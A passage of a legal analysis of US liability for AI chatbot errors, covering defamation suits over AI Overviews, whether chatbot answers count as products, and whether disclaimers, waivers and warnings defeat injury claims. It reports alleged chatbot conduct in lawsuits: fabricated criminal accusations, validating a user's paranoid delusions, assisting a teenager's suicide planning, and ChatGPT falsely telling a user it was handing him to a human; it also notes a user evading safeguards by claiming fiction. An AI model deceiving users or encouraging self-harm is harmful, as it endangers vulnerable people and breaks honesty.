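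A deployer in Air Canada's position might try to recover the money from the vendor whose model it used. It would face the warranty disclaimer and liability cap in its contract with that vendor, although neither would have affected Moffatt's claim.

### Pending cases against Google

Three American cases against Google may show whether the disclaimer argument works when readers are less skeptical than Riehl. Rulings in two of them mention disclaimers.

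James Keene, a former FBI operative, sued Google over AI Overviews that allegedly described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. In January 2026, Google told a federal court in Illinois that ordinary users would not take its overviews as fact because of the disclaimers that came with them, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). Its disclaimer read that AI "may include mistakes". In September, Judge Thomas Durkin allowed part of the case to continue, as Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reported. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) explains that the court treated whether a disclaimer had appeared at all as a disputed fact that it could not yet resolve.

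Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14. He alleges that he complained to Google in May 2025, that it apologized privately for an "unknown error", and that false overviews about him were still appearing in September 2026. Like Walters, he has to prove actual malice. A disclaimer shows only that Google knew some overviews would be wrong, but if Keene can prove that he complained, he can argue that Google knew these particular statements were false.

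Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, makes a similar claim against Google in Delaware. His complaint lists 22 false statements that Google's AI tools allegedly made between August and October 2025, including accusations of rape and invented criminal convictions. He says he sent Google's legal department two letters before the first of these statements. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over its chatbot but dropped that case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

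In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Google relied on *Walters* to argue that its warnings prevented any reasonable person from relying on the statements and negated any inference of malice. On July 24, Judge Adams rejected both arguments for now and refused to dismiss the case. Starbuck's complaint did not mention the disclaimers, and Google had not put them in evidence, so Adams could not tell how prominent they were, how they were worded, or whether the people who read the statements about Starbuck had seen them. The Georgia court in *Walters* had ruled only after seeing evidence that settled such questions.

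According to Adams' opinion, Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed the accusation, only that a reader would understand it as defamatory. That rule will still matter after this stage of the case. A vendor sued in Delaware cannot win just by showing that a reader like Riehl recognized the error. It has to show that the disclaimer would have changed how a reasonable person understood the answer.

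The ruling is otherwise little guide to Starbuck's chances, because at this stage a Delaware court asks only whether his claim could possibly succeed. Part of his evidence is also weak. He alleges that Google's AI generated admissions that it had sent falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google replied that Starbuck can't call its AI unreliable and then rely on those admissions. Adams left that argument and the disclaimers for later, but noted that Google had cited no case on how a disclaimer affects a claim of deliberate falsehood.

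The third claimant, Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, differs most from Walters. In late 2024 its sales representatives noticed that customers were canceling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said they had searched Google and read that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had never sued Wolf River. The company sued Google on March 11, 2025, and is seeking more than $100 million, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*.

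If the allegations are true, Wolf River, unlike Walters, has a measurable loss and readers who believed the accusation and acted on it. Google could still argue that reasonable customers would have checked before canceling. But it would find it harder to argue that nobody takes an AI Overview as fact if several customers testify that they did. A jury might also think it sensible to avoid a contractor merely suspected of fraud, particularly for an expensive installation.

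Google moved the case to federal court but missed a deadline in doing so, as a post in Reason's collection reports. In January 2026, the federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota state court without deciding whether the overview was defamatory or whether a disclaimer could excuse it.

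## Does US law treat a chatbot's answers as a product?

The user who ended up in hospital after taking 50 milligrams has a good reason to sue under strict product liability, because he would not have to prove that the vendor was careless. But strict liability covers only products, so this claim fails if a court decides that the chatbot's wrong answer was not one. Whether the vendor's accuracy disclaimer can defeat the claim matters only if the court treats the answer as a product.

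"Product" in tort law is a separate category from "goods" in the Uniform Commercial Code, so a court could treat a chatbot subscription as a service under the warranty rules and still allow a strict liability claim. According to scenarica's *The Warning Label*, no American appellate court has decided whether a generated answer is a product, so trial judges have to work from older cases about books, maps and video games.

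### A mushroom guide and a flight chart

In 1988 two mushroom enthusiasts relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, alleging that the book gave misleading information about identifying the most deadly species.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), readers who sued a book's publisher lost. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court applying California law, held that a book's paper and print may be a product but its ideas are not. Manufacturers can usually bear the cost of accidents better than their customers can, but the court's main concern was that strict liability, which applies without fault, might stop people from writing about useful subjects such as cutting trees or keeping bees. The readers suggested limiting strict liability to instructions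 for dangerous activities, but the court thought that line would be too hard to draw.

Other courts had reached the same result. One case cited in *Winter* resembles the tenfold-dose scenario. A nursing student was injured after trying a constipation remedy from a nursing textbook, and a federal court in Maryland rejected the strict liability claim.

Courts made an exception for pilots' charts. In four decisions between 1981 and 1985, two federal appeals courts and a California appeals court treated charts made by the company Jeppesen as products. One chart omitted the highest land near a landing site. The mushroom hunters argued that their guide was similar because it also described natural features to people doing something hazardous.

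The Ninth Circuit, which had decided two of the chart cases, disagreed. It compared charts, which it called "highly technical tools", to a compass, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use one. It added that software "that fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might belong with the charts. That last point was a passing remark, so later courts don't have to follow it.

The distinction is less clear than the court made it sound. A mushroom hunter acts on a description of a deadly species in much the same way that a pilot acts on an altitude read from a chart. The court's worry about authors probably explains the result better than any difference between the two publications.

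### Which one does a chatbot resemble?

A chatbot that writes an essay about honesty acts much like an author. When it answers a question about a dose, it is more like an instrument, because it supplies a number that the user acts on. A general-purpose chatbot does both, so neither comparison fits the whole service. An app that only calculates doses would be much closer to a chart.

How a vendor sells its software may also affect whether courts treat it as a product. Hogan Lovells reports in *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* that courts have been reluctant to treat standalone software as a product, particularly if it gives information or advice. The firm adds that claimants increasingly argue for strict liability over health technology that is part of a device or that companies market as influencing clinical outcomes.

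Some of the reasoning in *Winter* applies poorly to AI vendors. Putnam bought finished copies of the mushroom guide from a British publisher and neither wrote nor edited it. The readers could at least try to sue the guide's two authors, whereas a chatbot's answer has no separate author. The concern about silencing writers is also weaker, because nobody at the vendor was trying to say that the dose was 50 milligrams. The vendor could reply that strict liability might make it block all medical questions, and users would then lose the correct answers too.

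The accuracy disclaimer could also affect whether a chatbot's answers count as a product. If software is a product, like a chart, when it fails to do what its maker designed it to do, the vendor can cite the disclaimer as evidence that it never designed the chatbot to give verified doses. Advertising that promised reliable medical answers would weaken that argument.

### What the court decided in *Garcia*

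Character.AI is an app where users talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using it in April 2023 and became attached to a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

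On May 21, 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss the product liability claims. The defendants had argued that the chatbot app was a service, relying on what McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) describe as the prevailing theory that software is not a product.

Florida follows the 1965 Restatement, which gives examples of products, such as cars and water heaters, but no definition. The 1998 version defines a product as tangible personal property, but also includes other things if people distribute and use them in a sufficiently similar way. Conway accepted that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or information as products, but noted that they disagree about social media. One California court had found Facebook more like a service, while another had examined the features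 of several platforms one by one.

Conway then followed a Florida ruling about the ride-hailing company Lyft. A man hit by a Lyft driver claimed the company's app had distracted the driver. The trial court treated the app as a product because the claim was about a defect in the app, not any ideas it contained.

Garcia objected both to what the chatbots had said about sex and suicide and to the app's design. She alleged that the app did not check users' ages, gave its characters human mannerisms, and gave users no way to report problems or filter out indecent content. Conway held that Character.AI was a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app" and not from ideas or expressions within it.

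So *Garcia* does not establish that a chatbot's answers are products. It was also an early ruling on a motion to dismiss, so Judge Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. She said she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech, so the company could raise its free speech defense again later.

It never got that far. The court refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal immediately, and the parties announced a settlement on January 7, 2026 (Rinkerman, 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*). Character.AI has since gone bankrupt, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Even a claimant who won against the company might therefore struggle to collect.

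Lawyers disagree about how much the case decided. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) presents it as a rejection of the argument that software can never be a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, a defense-side article, says the product question remained open. Conway did reject the categorical argument, but she left open how much of the harm came from the app's design and how much from the conversations.

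### Lawsuits since *Garcia*

Parties in later lawsuits have argued at length over whether chatbots are products, but the main orders so far are procedural. In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve suits against OpenAI for joint handling (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. The proceeding's title, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), does not mean that the San Francisco Superior Court has accepted that ChatGPT is a product. In its filings in the same proceeding, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service".

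In April, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause *Lyons v. OpenAI* while a related state case went ahead. The suit concerns the suicide of a man who had killed his mother, and its claims include strict liability. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) describes a decision about whether to wait for the state court, not whether ChatGPT is a product.

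Vendors are asking judges to reject the product label. Google argued in May that chatbots' changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports the company's argument that ChatGPT is not a product, "much less a defective one". Vandana Joshi, who represents one victim's estate, argues that OpenAI itself has described ChatGPT as a product.

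Vendors can cite little authority that deals directly with injuries. Ayanian writes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have typically viewed software as a service, but supports this by citing a 1984 California tax case about programs on punch cards.

Some claimants call ChatGPT a service rather than a product. The insurer Nippon Life has sued OpenAI because someone used ChatGPT to conduct litigation without a lawyer. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame*, the suit treats OpenAI as a provider of professional services and accuses it of practicing law without a license. This approach avoids having to separate design from content, since professional liability covers bad advice. But a malpractice claimant must normally prove carelessness and an agreement to give advice.

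Congress could settle the question, as the EU has done by including software in its new directive. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability to AI systems. But under the text that Rinkerman reproduces, a claimant alleging a bad design or a missing warning would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The bill's other two claims, for breach of an express warranty and for an "unreasonably dangerous" defect, do not require that proof.

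### When the defect is the answer itself

The plaintiff in *Garcia* could point to features unrelated to whether any statement was true. The tenfold dose is a harder case because an adult asked an ordinary question, the chatbot worked as usual, and the number was wrong. Under *Winter* that number is information, and under *Garcia* it looks like an idea within the app.

Claimants therefore describe wrong answers as the result of bad design. Joshi's complaint lists among ChatGPT's hazards false outputs "that appear authoritative" and a presentation style that leads people to rely on it for important decisions. In a suit filed on November 4, 2026, a girl identified as Emma claims that Google's Gemini diagnosed her with severe psychological disorders when she was 13. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by her lawyers, lists defective design and failure to warn among her claims.

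A Florida pastor's suit against OpenAI over a pulmonary embolism may be the purest example of a claim based on a chatbot's answers. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that he blames inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, for his delay in getting care.

The user in the dose example could allege that the vendor should have checked doses against a pharmaceutical reference. An advantage of this allegation is that an expert can test it. Suppose the chatbot gets 20 of 1,000 dose questions wrong without the check, but only 2 with it. The check would then prevent nine in ten errors, so it probably would have prevented the one in this case.

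Such a test also helps with a problem raised by the National Law Review, which suggests that the usual design-defect analysis may not suit language models because nobody can trace an output to specific programming. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level," why a model makes the choices it does. Under such a test, the user only needs to show that a feasible design would have caught the "50", not explain why the model produced it.

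The claim faces a legal difficulty because a dose check's only purpose is to change what the answer says. The mushroom hunters could have complained that Putnam's publishing process lacked a fact-check, but the Ninth Circuit held that publishers have no duty to investigate their books' accuracy. The user's best reply is that Putnam passed on someone else's work, while the vendor built the system that produced the error. He can also cite the court's remark that a compass can be defective if it "malfunctions and leads you over a cliff", even though it only gives information.

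The user could instead complain that the chatbot sounded too sure of itself. This resembles the complaint about human mannerisms in *Garcia*, because it concerns how the chatbot presents every answer, right or wrong. The vendor would argue that tone is part of expression, and that the notice beside the answer was there to make users less confident in it. The user would then have to show that he wouldn't have taken the drug if the chatbot had sounded less sure about "50 milligrams".

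Another possible defect is the lack of a referral to a doctor or pharmacist. In *Winter*, the court refused to require a warning that the book was incomplete, partly because Putnam could not have known what to warn about without checking the text. An AI vendor can often identify a risky subject without knowing whether the answer is correct. DeepSeek told the Italian competition authority that it already added a notice to answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine. But a claim over a missing referral is close to a failure-to-warn claim, and the user would still need to prove that they would have followed the referral.

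Whether any of this works depends on how judges read *Garcia*. Judge Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Read broadly, that reasoning covers every wrong answer, because everything a chatbot produces depends on its design. The exception for ideas and expressions would then exclude very little.

A judge who takes the exception seriously might ask whether the claimant would still have a complaint if everything the chatbot said had been true. Garcia would, because a missing age check can harm a child even when the chatbot's answers are true, but the user who was given the wrong dose would not. His claim may survive a motion to dismiss if he names a specific missing safeguard, but I would not rely on that claim alone against a general-purpose chatbot.

 

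Two other defenses could defeat the claim even if a judge accepts the design argument. The first is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for publishing other people's content. Joshi argues that this protection does not apply because OpenAI helps create ChatGPT's content. That is a strong reply, but it draws attention to the content, which a design claim is supposed to avoid. The second is free speech. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that if the First Amendment protects chatbot output, most tort claims, including negligence claims, will probably fail.

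Even if a chatbot's answers don't count as a product, the user can still sue for negligence. Judge Conway let that claim proceed too, because the defendants had allegedly created a foreseeable risk they could control when they released the app. The vendor would cite *Winter*, where the negligence claim failed, but Putnam, the defendant in that case, had only distributed a book.

A vendor that sells to clinics can also argue that its license makes the clinic responsible for medical decisions. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, which Hogan Lovells describes, the license for heart disease prevention software made the clinic responsible for interpreting scans and making diagnoses. The court held that the developer therefore owed no duty of care on those matters. If a doctor at the clinic had prescribed the 50 milligrams, the vendor could argue that it owed no duty of care over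 the dose.

### Why lost money usually isn't enough

Even if a chatbot is a product, the economic loss rule keeps most purely financial claims out of product liability. The details vary by state, but a business that loses money because a product worked badly generally cannot sue in tort and has to rely on its contract. Tort law applies when the product injures someone or damages other property.

The rule is usually justified on the grounds that businesses can negotiate over financial risk and set prices to reflect it, while nobody negotiates in advance over a stranger's injury. The rule also keeps one defect from leading to a long series of claims, since a single failure can cost customers, their suppliers and their suppliers' lenders money.

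Neither the user's $50,000 hospital bill nor the relative's bill is a purely economic loss, because both result from bodily injuries. The relative never used the chatbot, but Florida, for example, extends strict liability to foreseeable bystanders, and a vendor can easily foresee that people will ask about medicine for their families.

The clinic's $40,000 write-off falls under the rule because the drugs were undamaged. If an AI agent had instead set the clinic's refrigerator to the wrong temperature and ruined its vaccines, that would be damage to other property, and the clinic could at least try to bring a product liability claim.

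Investors who lose money on a chatbot's wrong figures would face both the economic loss rule and the older cases about publishers. *Winter* cites decisions against investors who had relied on inaccurate financial publications, including one about a description of corporate bonds in the *Wall Street Journal*. Those decisions concerned what publishers owe their readers, so they are a separate obstacle.

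There are exceptions, most commonly for fraud. Some states also allow negligent misrepresentation claims against businesses that supply information to guide others, and the clinic could argue that a chatbot vendor is such a business. But the accuracy disclaimer makes the clinic's reliance look less reasonable, and the clinic would still face the liability cap in its contract.

The clinic might also prefer the court to call the chatbot a service, because Wisconsin, for example, applies the economic loss rule to buyers of goods. But a contract that excludes tort liability can still defeat a service customer's negligence claim, as Marquette's case showed.

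## Can a warning or waiver defeat an injury claim in the United States?

A waiver protects a vendor because the user agrees in advance not to sue, or to accept less money, while a warning protects it by telling the user about a danger so that the user can avoid it.

If a chatbot is a product, American courts will generally ignore a waiver when someone suffers bodily injury. A warning has more effect, mainly against a claim that the vendor failed to warn, but it is a weak defense against a claim that the vendor could have built a safer chatbot.

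### Why waivers fail in product cases

In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to enforce a car manufacturer's warranty disclaimer. Claus Henningsen had bought a new Plymouth for his wife, Helen, in 1955. Ten days after delivery, the steering failed and she hit a wall. In small print on the back of the order form, the manufacturer promised only to replace defective parts, for 90 days or 4,000 miles, and disclaimed every other warranty. The other big American car makers used the same form, so the couple could not have found better terms elsewhere. The court also let Helen sue, although she had signed nothing.

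Her claim was still for breach of warranty. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), California's Supreme Court moved such claims out of contract law. William Greenman was using a power tool as a lathe when a piece of wood flew out and hit his head. The manufacturer argued that he had taken too long to notify it of a breach of warranty, as sales law required. Justice Roger Traynor replied that the liability came from tort law, not from an agreement, so the notice rule did not apply. He added that a manufacturer could not "define the scope of its own responsibility for defective products".

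A year later, in *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), the same court applied this reasoning to a disclaimer. Chester Vandermark and his sister were hurt when his new Ford left the freeway, and he blamed the brakes. The dealer had limited its contractual liability to replacing parts, but the court called that limit "immaterial" to a strict liability claim.

The American Law Institute took the same position in its 1965 Restatement and again in section 18 of the 1998 version. Under section 18, disclaimers, limited remedies and waivers "do not bar or reduce" an otherwise valid product liability claim for injury to a person from a new product. The Institute reasoned that ordinary buyers lack the information and bargaining power to negotiate fairly over such risks. A chatbot subscriber, for example, can't judge the risk of a tenfold dose error when the contract gives no error rate.

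The words "or reduce" extend the rule to liability caps. A vendor could not use an "as is" clause to defeat a user's claim for a $50,000 hospital bill, or a $100 cap to shrink it. The Restatement does not bind courts, but *Vandermark* binds lower courts in California, where claimants have filed many of the injury suits against OpenAI.

Section 18 does not help the clinic because its loss was purely financial. The Institute also left open whether well-informed consumers with strong bargaining power, such as members of a large organization that negotiates for them, could trade away some protection, but people who click "accept" on a chatbot's standard terms are not in that position.

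### When a negligence waiver can work

All this assumes that the chatbot is a product. A judge who followed *Garcia* might apply *Vandermark* to a defect in a chatbot app but not to the ideas in its answers. If the judge calls the chatbot a service, the user has to sue for negligence, and many states let customers sign away negligence claims.

In *Grebing v. 24 Hour Fitness* (2015), a gym member hurt his head when a clip on an exercise machine failed. A California appeals court held that the release he had signed when he joined defeated his negligence claim. His strict liability claim also failed, because the gym mainly provided a fitness service. An AI vendor could argue that a chatbot subscription is mainly a service too. The user could reply that the vendor built the model that gave the wrong dose, whereas the gym had bought its machine from someone else.

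Courts do limit these releases. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court struck down a release that a hospital had required a patient to sign on admission. The court listed several warning signs, including a business that offers an essential service to the public, a standard contract, and no option to pay more for protection against negligence. Chatbot terms are standard and offer no such option. But chatbot users rarely need the service as urgently as a patient entering a hospital, and California courts have upheld releases for gyms and dangerous sports.

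A waiver can also fail because of its wording. In *Gross v. Sweet* (1979), New York's highest court let a student parachutist sue despite his signed waiver, because the form did not make plain that it covered the school's own negligence. By that standard, OpenAI's consumer liability cap looks weaker than Anthropic's, because only Anthropic's mentions negligence.

Even a clear release usually doesn't cover gross negligence. Louisiana's civil code voids any clause that limits liability in advance for physical injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), California's Supreme Court held that a contract cannot cap damages for willful injury. So claimants have a reason, beyond punitive damages, to allege that a vendor knew about a danger and launched the chatbot anyway.

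A waiver doesn't bind people who never agreed to it, such as the relative. The position of heirs is less certain, because their wrongful death claim may depend on what the company owed the person who died. In *Madison v. Superior Court* (1988), a student drowned during a scuba class after signing a release. A California appeals court held that he could not waive his family's claim. The family still lost, because he had agreed to bear the risk himself, so the organizers owed him no duty of care. Heirs don't face that problem in a strict liability case, because the user's own waiver had no effect.

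The contract can still determine where a user brings the claim. In *Marmet Health Care Center v. Brown* (2012), the US Supreme Court held that states cannot categorically exempt injury and death claims from arbitration agreements. If the user in the tenfold-dose case did not opt out of OpenAI's arbitration clause within 30 days, he may keep his whole claim but have to present it to an arbitrator instead of a jury.

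### Can a warning excuse an unsafe design?

A warning does not require agreement, so the objections to waivers do not apply to it. Under comment j to section 402A of the 1965 Restatement, a seller who gives a warning "may reasonably assume that it will be read and heeded", and a product that is safe for people who follow the warning is not defective.

An AI vendor could argue from comment j that its chatbot is not defective because a notice told the user to check the answer, and a user who checks every dose with a pharmacist comes to no harm. But the same argument would excuse nearly any error, however easy it was to prevent.

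The 1998 Restatement rejected this approach. Under comment l to section 2, warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". If a manufacturer can reasonably remove a danger by changing the design, it should do that rather than rely on a warning that leaves a significant part of the danger in place. The comment notes that some users never receive the warning, and others are inattentive or have little motivation to follow it.

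The Texas Supreme Court adopted comment l in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). Roberto Martinez was mounting a 16-inch tire on a 16.5-inch wheel when the tire exploded. A label on the tire warned against ever doing this and showed an explosion throwing a worker into the air. The court still upheld the jury's finding that the design was defective, because the manufacturer could have used a stronger wire in the tire's edge, as some competitors already did. The label was far more specific than any chatbot's accuracy disclaimer.

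In the earlier example, checking doses against a pharmaceutical reference cuts a chatbot's errors from 20 per 1,000 questions to 2. Under comment l, the vendor cannot rely on a notice for the 18 errors the check would have caught, only for the other two, and only if it has no reasonable way to prevent them. The result depends on whether a safer design was reasonable, given its cost and how many useful answers it would block. A vendor that could avoid dose errors only by refusing every medical question would have a much better defense.

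Not all states follow comment l. Oregon's legislature has told its courts to apply the comments to section 402A, including comment j. California uses two tests from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). A claimant can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the claimant can show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

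An accuracy disclaimer could seriously weaken the first kind of claim, since someone who has read that a chatbot makes mistakes has less reason to expect perfect answers. For the tenfold dose, the second kind of claim is safer because the notice does not raise the cost of the dose check.

### Is "can make mistakes" an adequate warning?

An inadequate warning does not defeat even a failure-to-warn claim. Courts look at whether users were likely to notice the warning and whether it identified the danger, its severity and how to avoid it.

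In *Spruill v. Boyle-Midway* (1962), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for the family of a 14-month-old who died after drinking furniture polish. The label warned prominently about fire, and smaller print below said the polish might be harmful if swallowed, especially by children. A jury could find that the second warning was too easy to miss and too mild, given that a small amount could kill a child.

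"Can make mistakes" also doesn't identify the danger or how severe it could be. A mistake could be a misspelled name or a fatal dose, and nothing in the notice suggests the second is possible. A general-purpose chatbot can be wrong about anything, so a permanent notice listing every possible danger would be too long to read, but a vendor can make a notice depend on the question. An answer about medicines could carry its own warning, such as "This dose may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Check the label or ask a pharmacist before taking it."

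The notice's best feature is that it appears on the same screen as the answer, whereas the more detailed warnings about professional advice are in the terms of use. But the same words appear under a dinner recipe and a drug dose, so they give the user no reason to take more care with the dose. The instruction to check is useful only if it tells users what to check the answer against, since asking the chatbot again might produce the same wrong dose.

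A company can also undo a good warning by promoting the product too aggressively. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co.* (1973), the maker of an antibiotic had warned doctors that the drug could cause a fatal blood disease. California's Supreme Court held that a jury could still find the warning inadequate because the company's marketing had led doctors to discount it.

State attorneys general are now collecting evidence that could support a similar argument about chatbots. On October 14, 2026, eight states filed coordinated consumer protection suits against OpenAI. The states accuse the company of falsely presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", and their examples of harm include dangerous medical advice (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). An injured user could also cite the same statements by OpenAI to argue that the company had weakened its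 own notice.

### What a warning can still do for the vendor

An adequate warning normally defeats the failure-to-warn claim. If the warning was inadequate, the claimant still has to prove causation by showing that a better one would have prevented the injury. Many states make this easier by presuming that people would have followed an adequate warning, which applies comment j's assumption in the claimant's favor. Courts applying California law have generally declined to presume this, so claimants there need evidence of it.

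People who did not read a warning have particular difficulty blaming an injury on its wording. In *Ramirez v. Plough, Inc.* (1993), a baby developed Reye's syndrome, a rare and serious illness, after taking aspirin. His mother could not read English and had not asked anyone to translate the label. California's Supreme Court held that she could not blame the injury on the label's wording. A chatbot user who never looked at the notice would face the same objection, unless he complained that the vendor made the notice too hard to see.

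Claimants have begun to plead causation by alleging that an adequate warning would have changed the user's behavior. In a suit over the suicide of Zane Shamblin, 23, his parents allege that OpenAI failed to warn users about psychological dependency. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), they say that adequate warnings would have made him more skeptical and prompted him to seek help from people. They also allege that ChatGPT falsely told him it was handing him over to a human, then continued the conversation itself.

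A vendor can also use a warning to argue misuse. In California, misuse is a complete defense only if it was the sole cause of the harm and was so unusual that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. A written rule against a particular use weakens that defense because it is evidence that the vendor foresaw the use.

A warning may help a vendor most by reducing the damages. Most states compare the fault of the claimant and the defendant, and California has done so in strict liability cases since 1978. If a jury found a user 40% at fault for not checking a dose, a $50,000 award would fall to $30,000. In some states, a claimant who is more than half at fault gets nothing. Even an imperfect warning can increase the user's share of the fault.

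### OpenAI's answer in *Raine*

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August for wrongful death, defective design and failure to warn. In its answer, filed on November 25, OpenAI treated its terms of use partly as a waiver and partly as a warning.

NBC News quoted OpenAI's answer to the lawsuit in *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. OpenAI raised Section 230 as a defense and blamed the death on Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. It pointed out that its terms bar people under 18 from using the service without a parent's consent, and bar anyone from using it for suicide or self-harm or from bypassing its safeguards. It also cited the limitation of liability section, in which users accept that they use ChatGPT "at your sole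 risk" and will not treat its output as their only source of truth.

According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, OpenAI also cited its accuracy disclaimer, pointing to an FAQ page that tells users to check ChatGPT's answers for themselves before relying on them.

This part of the defense fits the facts badly. The parents allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from seeking help, gave him information about methods and offered to help write a suicide note. False information is not their main complaint, and verifying what ChatGPT told him would not have protected him. An FAQ page is also a poor place for a warning, and as a minor Raine could probably have canceled the contract.

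The warnings ChatGPT gave during the conversations are better evidence for OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claim that the chatbot directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. Those messages addressed the actual danger when it arose. OpenAI accuses Raine of a "failure to heed warnings" and says he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT.

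The parents acknowledge that ChatGPT repeatedly gave him a hotline number, but say he could easily get past the warnings, for example by saying he was working on a fictional character. They also say OpenAI instructed the model, in its own rulebook, to "assume best intentions" and not ask users to clarify what they meant. If a jury accepts that account, the number of warnings may even hurt OpenAI, because it suggests the system detected the danger more than 100 times and continued the conversation.

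The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Carrier Management (2025). After Raine's parents sued, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit a teenager's use and receive alerts if the teenager may be in distress. California allows claimants in strict liability cases to cite such later improvements, so Raine's parents can use the controls as evidence that a safer design was possible.

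No court has ruled on these arguments. In February 2026 a judge grouped *Raine* with other suits and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). In the latest reported order, on August 4, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the claimants' lead lawyers, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. The litigation was still under way on December 1, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*.

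### Two estates, one chatbot

The murder-suicide case involves a user and someone who was not part of his conversations with the chatbot. On August 5, 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. He had spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT, which allegedly encouraged his belief that his mother was spying on him and trying to kill him. The executor of Adams's estate sued OpenAI in state court, and the administrator of Soelberg's estate, Emily Lyons, sued in federal court.

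On April 13, 2026, Judge Seeborg let the federal case continue alongside the state one. He did not decide whether OpenAI had given adequate warnings, but he explained why the two claims might have different outcomes. "Failure to warn depends on defendants' knowledge, actual or constructive, of the risk," he wrote, as quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. OpenAI might have known that ChatGPT could make a delusional user harm himself without knowing that such a user might attack someone else, or the reverse.

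This reasoning is unhelpful to vendors that rely on one general notice. If the duty to warn depends on what a vendor knew about a particular risk, whether the warning was adequate should depend on that risk too. Soelberg would not have learned from "can make mistakes" that the chatbot might reinforce a delusion, and no notice on his screen could have warned his mother.

Lyons also relies on consumer expectations. In her complaint, quoted by the Daily Journal, she argues that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to "validate a user's paranoid delusions" and put family members in danger. An accuracy disclaimer lowers expectations of factual accuracy, but it is hard to argue that it prepares people for this behavior. As of June, Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* listed no ruling after the one in April.

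### The suits over wrong medical advice

Accuracy disclaimers matter most when someone claims to have believed a wrong answer. One example is the Nelson family's suit over their son's overdose, filed on May 12, 2026. According to Pain News Network's *Lawsuit Claims ChatGPT’s ‘Unlicensed Practice of Medicine’ Led to Teen’s Death*, ChatGPT allegedly advised Sam Nelson to take Xanax for nausea from a high dose of kratom. Bloomberg Law adds that ChatGPT allegedly suggested he could also take Benadryl.

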